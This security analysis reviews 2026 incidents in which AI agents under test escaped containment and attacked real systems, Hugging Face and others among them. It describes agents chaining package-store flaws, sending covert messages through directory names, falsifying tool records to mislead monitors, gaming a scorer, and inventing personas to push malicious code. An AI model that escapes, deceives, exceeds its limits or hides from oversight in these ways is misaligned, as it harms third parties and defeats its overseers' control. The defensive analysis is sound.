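No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If $N$ is the number of tasks discussed, an unsolved task was

$$\frac{0.93N/198}{0.07N/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. The two findings are probably related, because an agent that cannot finish its task has more time to look for ways around it.

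Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents may have solved some of those tasks by another method, since only 22% of tasks went unsolved. By either measure, OpenAI was giving a large number of persistent agents work that they could not complete honestly.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these runs. Only about 1,200 used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% took part. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat.

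Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face thought that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The second account is better supported because Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from the agents' actions.

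The scorer in OpenAI's runs made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they had already produced and received full marks.

Training probably contributed too. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found agents receiving rewards for getting around missing tools. One agent, which had to recreate a program it could test but not read, found a way to read the program, copied it and scored well. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Rewards for official teamwork may also have taught the model to treat notes from strangers as requests from colleagues. The outside investigation did not cover training, so these explanations rest on OpenAI's own analysis.

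In early experiments, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software it uses in its products, which reduced the rate at which they attacked infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. But if 700 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction still leaves seven, and single agents made several of the discoveries that the rest relied on.

### Four boundaries that failed

The shared credential violated least privilege because it let agents write to the store when they only needed to fetch packages from it. It also undermined complete mediation, because the store could not distinguish between thousands of runs using the same login. Giving each run its own read-only token would also let responders cut off one agent without interrupting the others.

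OpenAI's July 6 repair removed the credential, but agents could still write to the rebuilt store. They could create directories without logging in, and they used the directory names as messages.

The notes were a storage channel in Lampson's sense, and the sharing that made them possible violated the principle of least common mechanism. A directory name holds very little, so the agents split their files into pieces. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,161 files from the week of the attack, spread over about 973,000 entries, or about 190 per file. A designer thinking only of the store's intended use would probably not have seen directory names as a way to send a file.

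The notes also changed the odds of a breakout. Suppose 20,000 isolated agents each have one chance in 10,000 of finding a way to the internet. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

If the agents were properly isolated, one would expect about two to get out, each on its own. A shared message board lets any agent that reads it use the first discovery.

The shared state also outlasted individual runs. On July 19, agents using a different research model found secret keys and working code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Another agent replaced a trusted container image in the store's cache with its own. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute, but the store could have delivered hostile code to runs whose containers were intact.

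The package store was also a confused deputy. It had permission to contact the internet, and agents got it to use that permission for their own purposes. OpenAI's network controls checked where a container tried to connect but did not adequately check where the store connected on the container's behalf. Under Lampson's rule, the store had to be confined or trustworthy, but it was neither because it had an outside connection and several undiscovered flaws.

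The July 6 repair amounted to a blocklist, since it blocked the routes that responders knew about. With an allowlist, the store would have refused every destination except the few registries it needed, so a new flaw in the store would have given agents much less access. The web cache had a related weakness, because it was meant for reading the web but also forwarded requests that changed data. On May 26, agents in an unrelated workload used it to create files and a small relay program on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack.

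People repeatedly detected problems, but nobody stopped the runs for long. A team saw forbidden internet access in May, responders understood the scan on June 27, and on July 5 they knew that agents had taken over the store. This went against the spirit of fail-safe defaults, which would require a reason to continue a run once a protection had failed. OpenAI let the June run continue because nobody had established a sufficient reason to stop it. The company has since said it will specify who can pause a run and which findings require a response.

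June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 and July 19 were Sundays, which may have made it harder to reach someone with authority over an expensive experiment. This is another reason to decide in advance what the person on call can do without approval.

### What held

On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, as designed. This supports enforcing network limits outside the machine that runs the untrusted code. The same agent then got out through the package store, so the block would have been much more useful if the same limits had applied to the store.

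The agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems on July 19 escaped from a container through the kernel it shared with its host. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes from the incident that kernel vulnerabilities prevent containers from providing containment. This is too general, since the kernel flaw was already public and an update might have fixed it. But an operator who relies on containers alone has to install such updates before agents can exploit the flaws. Within days, OpenAI required microVMs for these workloads as part of a larger redesign.

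Modal says that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". A Modal customer had put an application online that did not require a login, and the agents took over the container it ran in. They did not reach other customers or Modal's own systems. This is limited evidence that Modal's isolation would withstand an attack, because the agents were trying to get an internet connection and a place to run code, and the container gave them both, so they had little reason to attack the boundary around it.

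The outside base had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster, so the agents had to go in through the public dataset service. Inside the cluster, some narrow permissions slowed the attack. One agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials and used them to look up that machine, but Hugging Face's system denied its requests for wider lists and secrets. This did not stop the attack, because other agents found more powerful credentials elsewhere.

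Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort through security records and look for connections between alerts. The company closed the routes the agents had used, replaced credentials and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. The agents did not alter its public models or published software, but they did change one private code repository and propose an update that nobody merged.

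Hugging Face also needed a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commercial providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A security team that plans to rely on a hosted model should check in advance whether it can be used to analyse records of an attack.

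The attack was already fading when Hugging Face intervened. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget. Hugging Face's daily counts are consistent with this account, as activity on July 12 was about half the previous day's level. Hugging Face removed the remaining agents, but an unrelated shutdown at OpenAI probably did more to end the attack.

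The agents also took much less than they could have. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests, although they had held keys to databases, staff messages and source code. Their blast radius was most of the company, and the damage stayed small mainly because they were looking for one thing. Even so, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to *SEC536*, a SANS security training course.

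### What outsiders could confirm

Much of the story before July 8 comes only from OpenAI, which had an interest in how it was told. Its account of the June 27 decision is more believable because it is damaging to the company. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings, but OpenAI had hired it.

| Part of the account | Who reports it | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in May and June | OpenAI | The investigators saw one transcript from June 26, in which an agent finds an existing message board |
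| Flaws in the package store | OpenAI | JFrog worked with OpenAI on repairs and published them |
| Number of agents and messages, and their reasoning | Wijk and colleagues | They examined the records themselves, but OpenAI supplied them |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI's records agree on the main steps, and the agents left files in public places |
| Direct egress block held | OpenAI | The investigators did not assess safeguards |
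| Modal's platform held | Modal, quoted by OpenAI | This is Modal's judgement of its own product |
| Break-in at OpenAI on July 19 | OpenAI | It falls outside the period the investigators studied |

The evidence for the flaws and for the attack itself is strong. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model*, JFrog, the store's maker, says the models discovered and combined vulnerabilities to escape. JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight separate flaws, according to Willison (2026) in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. For *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, the security company HiddenLayer examined more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories, giving it evidence that did not come through OpenAI.

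Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. To check for gaps, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had parts missing or ended early, so they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential information from their report. They did not check OpenAI's own report.

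They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material, because there was too much for three people. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts are less vulnerable to these problems than the descriptions of what agents intended, because many of the counts can be checked with a simple search of the records.

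The two reports are hard to reconcile on falsified tool records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to falsify these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors used. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, or about 7%. Agents had replaced part of the software that carried out their commands, so a transcript could show one command while a different one ran. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests.

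The two companies' staff may have been looking at different records. Either way, write-once storage would not have solved the problem, because it preserves false entries too. A trustworthy record has to come from a part of the system that the agent cannot change.

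## Other test environments that reached real systems, April to September 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three organisations that Claude models had broken into. By late September, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had reported that models under test had acted against real systems or people. Australia's government had also announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare website.

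Most of these tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network to get the flag. All four companies used Irregular, a contractor that builds simulated networks and runs models in them.

| Case | What the test intended | Boundary absent or open | What the model touched | Who noticed, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at Irregular, from April | Find a flag in a simulated network with no internet | Internet connection open by mistake | Three organisations, including several hundred rows of one's data; 15 systems that ran a malicious package | Anthropic, roughly three months after the earliest incident |
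| OpenAI at Irregular | Find hidden information in a simulated network with no internet | The same | One real website and its data | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 |
| Meta at Irregular | Measure hacking ability on a capture-the-flag task | The same | One company's internal systems | Irregular's customers knew by late July; Meta disclosed the case on August 5 |
| Google at Irregular, May | Retrieve information from a fictional company's software | The same | Three companies' systems | Irregular, which told Google about two months later |
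| AISI, July 25 to 28 | Attack simulated networks, using the internet to download tools | Internet open on purpose, with safeguards off | GitHub, an open-source project and its maintainer | AISI's security team, up to three days after the first action |
| OpenAI and Medicare, June 19 | Answer questions about public medical spending | A flaw in the Medicare portal let the agent past its limits | Program files, settings and a list of files | OpenAI, within 54 days; it told Australia after 83 |

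### A network left open by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the fullest account of the Irregular cases. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had led to a break-in.

Four of the six involved one real company. Irregular had invented a target for Claude Opus 4.7 to attack, with a name that matched a real website's domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database of production data.

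In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, for the fictional company to install. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude had not targeted this company, but it collected the scanner's credentials and used them to get further in. In the sixth run, an internal research model that couldn't reach its simulated target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

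OpenAI (2026) reports the same coincidence of names in its models' tests at Irregular. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) describes how Gemini guessed passwords at one company and used credentials from a public repository to get into others. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed its victim's internal systems.

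Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single scenario, in which the target company shared its name with a real one. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes three different scenarios. Neither the PyPI package nor the scan of 9,000 targets resulted from a shared name, so a different name would have prevented only some of the break-ins. The name explains why several models attacked one particular company, but they could attack real companies only because the network was open.

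None of these models had to escape from anything, as Irregular pointed out in a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The fix is therefore to check the network setting, since a stronger sandbox with the same setting would have made no difference.

Reading transcripts is a poor way to do that. If staff had read a random 1% of Anthropic's runs, their chance of seeing at least one of the six would have been

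$$1-0.99^6 \approx 6\%$$

and reading 10% would have raised it only to 47%. Irregular adds that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway, and that the break-ins usually came late, often hundreds of steps into a run. But the network was presumably open in every run of an affected test, including all those in which nothing went wrong. A small program that tried to contact an outside address before the first run would have found the fault immediately.

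### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI's testers deliberately let agents download tools from the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, to give the agents conditions close to those of a human attacker (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The testers ran one challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

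Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by an agent running Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented people on GitHub to press the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

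One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents reused its accounts. OpenAI's agents had communicated similarly through a package store. AISI's agents used a public website, so stronger isolation between their sandboxes would not have closed the channel as long as they could all write to that site.

A check for open connections would not have helped here, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. AISI has to narrow the access instead, so it is adding finer network controls like those it already used in other evaluations, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. Evaluators could also copy the tools that agents need into the simulated network beforehand. That would make the test less realistic, since a human attacker can look things up and use outside services, but it would still serve AISI's main reason for allowing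 internet access, which was to let agents download tools.

### A boundary overcome

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents first got past the controls meant to isolate them. In the Medicare case, the agent needed the web for its task, and the limit it got past was part of a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from documents that an Australian minister released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried Medicare's statistics portal, where it found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without a login. It read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients'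 records.

Nobody in the Australian government noticed the access. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs, but OpenAI didn't notify the government until September 10. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent the notice by email to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on September 15. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response.

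If an agent gets through a flaw in its own sandbox, the operator has to patch the flaw and add a second, independent barrier. Checking the settings wouldn't help much, since the sandbox may be set up as its designers intended. But OpenAI couldn't patch the Medicare portal, and no laboratory can inspect every website that an agent might visit. A laboratory can restrict what agents send to outside sites, and it can stop a run when an agent starts looking for ways around a refusal. The failed attempt at the health institute would have been a good moment to stop this run.

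### Why a prompt can't contain a model

Anthropic had told Claude in every affected test that it had no internet access. Telling a model this doesn't contain it, because a prompt changes what the model expects without changing the network. The statement is redundant if the network is closed and misleading if it is open, since real systems then look like part of the exercise.

Suppose a model treats the statement as 99.9% reliable. The odds that a website it finds is real then start at 1 to 999. Test designers make simulations realistic on purpose, so a convincing website hardly changes these odds. Even a clue ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation leaves them at about 1 to 100, and the model would need three such independent clues to reach even odds:

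$$\frac{1}{999}\times 10 \approx \frac{1}{100}, \qquad \frac{1}{999}\times 10^3 \approx 1$$

Mythos 5's written reasoning shows a reluctance to give up the premise that it was in a simulation. Early in the run it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided again that the environment was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities that vouched for its secure connections and partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. When automatic scanners began installing the package, the model took this to be part of the exercise too.

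Recognising that a target was real wasn't enough to protect it either. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually worked out that the company was real but continued the attack. The research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Google says Gemini also stopped once it realised it was inside real companies.

AISI's results give some reason to doubt Anthropic's view that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they had to leave alone. The results are an imperfect test of Anthropic's view because AISI hadn't told agents what they could do on the internet, and in some runs an error in the prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. Still, some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions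 they needed. An accurate prompt takes little effort to write and may well lower the chance of an attack, but it can't replace network controls that block out-of-scope connections.

### The contractor as a trust boundary

When a laboratory sends a contractor a model that can attack computers, often with its safeguards off, it relies on the contractor's network to contain the model. This handover crosses a trust boundary, which nobody had properly checked at Irregular. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding and says that neither side knew about the open connection. Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (quoted in Willison, 2026). A source told Sabin that Irregular and the laboratories hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. If so, one side may have considered the open connection a normal setting while the other considered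 it a fault.

Irregular was also a shared service in the same sense as a package store. One contractor's mistake affected four developers.

The laboratory should verify the isolation itself, because a contractor that has misunderstood the requirements will probably check for the wrong thing. The laboratory could set up its own server on the internet and, before each run, have a program inside the test environment try to contact it, both directly and through every shared service. If any message arrived, the run wouldn't start. This would take seconds, while Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations. The check has to happen every time because environments change. Irregular normally looks for real companies with the same name as an invented one, but it missed this match. It now wants to repeat the search before each run because people constantly register new domains.

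Someone also needs the authority to stop a run. AISI ran its own tests and watched its own network, and its staff terminated every run within an hour of the alert. When a contractor is involved, one organisation may see the problem while another controls the machines. Anthropic found its incidents on July 24 and told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. A contract could allow either side to stop a run without the other's agreement and require the contractor to warn every customer using the same environment within a day.

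OpenAI has said it will review stop conditions, notification, scope, internet access, isolation and credential handling in its outside testing. The Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta who at the company could approve a test with reduced safeguards, and whether its staff had watched this one live. A laboratory could settle both points with its contractor before handing over the model.

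### What the disclosed cases leave out

These cases are known only because someone found them and decided to disclose them, so there may well be others. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google at first kept its case private on the grounds that Gemini had done no damage, and confirmed it only after questions from The Wall Street Journal. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular didn't disclose the total number of incidents.

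The number of safe runs is mostly unknown as well. Anthropic's figures come to one break-in for every 23,500 runs, while at AISI one run in 12 involved unsanctioned action. These rates aren't comparable, because AISI counted attempts as well as successes, and its agents had open internet access and sometimes a task that looked impossible. Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, so the rate on machines that were online may have been higher. Irregular gives a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations but doesn't say how many it ran.

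The cases are also weak evidence about which models are safer. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, but the runs weren't independent because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. Sol's one case involved a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it identified its target as real, and that happened in a single run.

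## Rebuilding containment around the models, August to November 2026

On July 20, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, its engineers began closing the routes the agents had used. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, every workload in the research sandbox service had to run in a microVM, and at first none could make outgoing connections. Engineers also deleted the private links to the web cache and removed the package store from the service.

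The Stack reports that on July 1, ten days before agents broke into Hugging Face, an OpenAI engineer warned a conference that a model might attack the kernel in an "overzealous" attempt to help. But the agents got out mainly through the package store.

### The layers of the new design

The permanent design, which OpenAI was putting in place by August, assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine. It covers the sandboxes and the clusters they run on. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* lists the main layers as restricted containers, microVMs, identity controls, traffic filters, network segmentation and systems that stop a dangerous run. Most of the changes correspond to a failure in July.

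| Change | What it does | What went wrong in July |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVMs for untrusted code | Give each workload its own kernel | Agents escaped a container through the kernel it shared with its host |
| Several network controls | Keep one compromised workload or service from opening the internet or another internal network | The outbound block stopped direct connections but not those made through the package store |
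| An offline copy of the web | Lets models browse without contacting live sites | The web cache forwarded requests that changed data on other people's sites |
| Fewer shared services | Leave agents fewer places to meet and fewer programs to attack | The package store served as both a message board and a way out |
| A block on new public entrances | Keeps workloads from connecting internal machines to the internet | Agents created such entrances on July 19 |

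Those entrances were public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to machines inside. Agents used stolen credentials to set them up in OpenAI's cloud account, and they could have exposed part of the sandbox service to outsiders. Filtering the sandboxes' outgoing traffic would not have prevented this, because the agents were changing the network itself. OpenAI now blocks the creation of public load balancers.

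The offline copy of the web took more work. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* describes an internal search index, stored copies of web pages and a message board. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments but can communicate only with agents OpenAI has authorised. A collection that staff fill in advance needs no internet connection, unlike the July package store.

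OpenAI uses this arrangement for all frontier training and most evaluations. Its research environment still has some outside connections because staff need them to run and monitor experiments.

### A misconfigured name service

On August 18, OpenAI said it had designed its network controls so that no single compromise would be enough to reach the internet. On September 20, a single configuration mistake gave an agent limited internet access.

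The mistake was in DNS, the service that translates names such as example.org into network addresses. The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried to reach public search engines and failed. It then found that the environment's DNS service forwarded queries outside the environment, and it used those queries to ask a public chatbot questions.

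OpenAI responded by adding blocks at two independent layers and restricting DNS queries to an allowlist of domains and query types, an approach it had not used in the July repair of the package store. It also decided not to resume training that model.

Anthropic also began restricting its newest models' access to the live internet, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy on October 23. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* says Anthropic's restriction applies to internal evaluations, while Punto Informatico describes it as a change to training. Neither version would have been enough to prevent Anthropic's break-ins earlier in the year, which happened at a contractor where Anthropic and the contractor both thought the network was already closed.

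### Tests of containers and virtual machines

Published tests of containers support OpenAI's decision to require microVMs. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, placed models inside containers and told them to escape, in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. They ran each container inside a virtual machine and put a flag in the virtual machine's files, so a model could prove it had escaped the container without reaching the real host.

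The test consisted of 18 tasks, each with a known weakness added deliberately. The models were told to escape but not which weakness to look for. An expert rated the difficulty of the tasks from 1 to 5. A security professional would probably need less than half an hour for a task at level 1 or 2. Each model had five attempts at each task.

Large models usually succeeded at the two easiest levels, which included common configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model succeeded at level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar. Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had done so well that the benchmark could no longer measure progress. The newer models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million, so some of the improvement may have come from working longer.

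These figures don't measure how often a model would escape from a correctly configured, up-to-date container, because every container in the test had a security hole. But the researchers also found four ways out that they hadn't planned, two of which used default login details left in the virtual machine. Even people building an environment specifically to study escapes made ordinary mistakes, so a company in more of a hurry will probably make some too.

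A virtual machine is a stronger boundary, but *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, escaped from one. An engineer at the company asked the model to break out of an ordinary QEMU virtual machine on a Linux computer. After each escape, he repaired or replaced the vulnerable software and let the model try again.

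| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Kernel with a recently disclosed flaw | The model built an attack in about an hour, but it crashed the host |
| Updated kernel, with networking software from the Linux distribution | It escaped through flaws that the software's developers had fixed but the distribution had not |
| Latest versions of QEMU and the networking software | It escaped by combining four flaws, three of them previously unknown |
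| Firecracker | It crashed the host but did not escape |

Trail of Bits counts the first result as an escape, which seems generous. The model also had advantages. It was running outside the virtual machine, the engineer had turned off some of the host's processor protections, and he restarted the computer whenever it crashed. He didn't repeat the set-ups enough to give a failure rate. Still, two clear escapes show that an ordinary virtual machine can't be the only barrier around a model like this.

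Firecracker held up better, as expected from its much smaller codebase and short list of devices, though Trail of Bits thinks it might have failed with more time. A crash also does some damage on a shared machine, because it stops every workload on it.

### OpenAI attacks its own environment

OpenAI had tested its July sandbox before the agents escaped, but hadn't found the flaws they used. After the September failure, it ran a much harder test in which teams of agents attacked isolated copies of its research infrastructure, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents ran on its most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which it had not yet released.

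Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes three objectives: reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate between agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. It also tested whether the outer controls would still keep an agent off the internet, assuming the agent had already left its sandbox, got past the monitors and taken full control of the host machine.

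OpenAI published the results on October 23. They fall into four classes of weakness.

| Weakness | What the agents found | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine isolation | Combinations of flaws that let them out of microVMs | Reported and fixed flaws in several microVM projects |
| Services with outside connections | Flaws in almost every service, giving limited internet access | Patched the services and tightened their network limits |
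| Common software | Previously unknown flaws, including a serious one in Brotli, a widely used compression library | Contributed fixes to open-source projects |
| Shared hardware and services | Four covert channels between isolated agents | Added checks for covert communication |

OpenAI contributed patches to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Docker's Moby and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. Other companies rely on the same programs, so the patches should help them too.

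Most importantly, OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This is narrower than saying they found no route. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as admitting that, before the repairs, services kept for purposes such as logging and authentication gave agents "limited forms of internet access". A monitored route is still dangerous if nobody closes it in time. On September 20, staff took about two and a half hours to stop a run that monitoring had already flagged.

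The covert channels used the processor's cache, the timing of writes to shared storage, competition for processor time, and a store of security certificates in the offline web. OpenAI had replaced one shared service with another, the offline web. In most of these tests, OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a way to encode messages. Most of the channels were also slow and hard to use.

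A slow channel may be enough for agents that only need to pass a hint. At one bit a second, a 100-character message would take about 13 minutes. But two agents using the processor's cache have to be on the same machine at the same time and use the same code, which is hard to arrange if they have never communicated. The surest remedy is to give them separate machines, as researchers concluded in 2009 about cloud customers. OpenAI would then lose much of the saving from sharing hardware, so it may be reasonable to reserve separate machines for the riskiest runs.

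OpenAI tested its own work, and its October 23 statement gives no success rates. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the repairs. The results unfavourable to OpenAI are more believable, and anyone can inspect the patches to open-source software. The conclusion about the internet depends much more on OpenAI's judgement of what counts as easy or concealed.

### What several layers add up to

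Three independent layers that each fail once in 100 attacks would all fail together once in a million. As with RAND's security levels, a shared weakness cancels most of that benefit. If there is also one chance in 200 of a flaw that defeats all three, the total becomes

$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.005$$

This risk is about 5,000 times as high as before, and only half the risk with a single layer. The flaw in Brotli shows how layers could share a weakness. It affected Node.js and Bun, which run JavaScript programs, and Envoy, a network proxy. A company could use Node.js in an internal service and Envoy at its network gateway without realising that both depended on the same vulnerable code.

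Engineers therefore can't simply test each layer separately and multiply the results. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ stand for the failure of the inner, middle and outer layers, the correct rule is

$$P(A \cap B \cap C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \cap B)$$

The last term is the chance that the outer layer fails given that the other two have failed. An agent that controls the host may be much better able to attack the outer layer than one still in its sandbox. OpenAI's additional tests were useful because they started with the agent already in control of the host.

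Even a very small chance of escape becomes large over enough runs. With one chance in 10,000 per run, the chance of at least one escape in 30,000 runs is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 95\%$$

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July runs, so this is a realistic number. To keep the total chance of an escape below 1%, the chance per run would have to be under about one in three million. Testing could hardly establish such a low rate, since 95% confidence would require about nine million runs without an escape. An operator therefore has to rely on understanding why the layers should hold and on trying hard to break them.

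The calculation also changes if agents can save their progress for later agents, as they did in July with the keys left in the package store. Suppose each run has one chance in 100 of defeating the next layer. If every run starts from scratch, an agent has to defeat all three layers in a single run, which would take a million attempts on average. If progress carries over, it would take 300. Trail of Bits recommends giving each task a fresh environment and limiting how long agents can work, which would make it harder for them to build on earlier runs.

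### Whether containment can keep pace

Some critics thought OpenAI should have run the July tests offline from the start. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says such tests belong in an environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet", meaning one with no physical connection to it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, questions whether an air gap would be worth it. Research teams would effectively have to move into the data centres. He also doubts that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. An air gap would certainly have prevented the network attack on Hugging Face. It wouldn't stop agents inside the data centre from sharing information, and staff would still have to bring in software and take out results.

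According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer is regularly asked why the company doesn't just unplug its models. The engineer says that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the training environments, which need many different tools and resources, so isolation is hard to maintain even after it has been set up correctly. The engineer still considers sandboxing a tractable problem.

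Parts of the July incident were avoidable, which gives that optimism some support. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy" with its evaluations. Green, a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University, makes a similar criticism in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), noting that OpenAI rebuilt the package store in July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. A better-run sandbox would probably have contained the agents for longer.

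Green also notes that the agents found previously unknown flaws in the store, which patching alone could not have fixed. He thinks the known incidents may be only a small part of the total, because outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents on public websites. In OpenAI's red-team exercise in late September, agents found new flaws in an environment that the company had spent weeks strengthening, which makes it harder to blame everything on carelessness.

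The case for continuing to build layers is that defenders can use capable models too. Defenders can give these models the source code, let them search for as long as needed, and fix the flaws they find before an untrusted agent finds them. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. It has reserved computing power for continuous testing of this kind, and the results now help it decide whether frontier training can go ahead.

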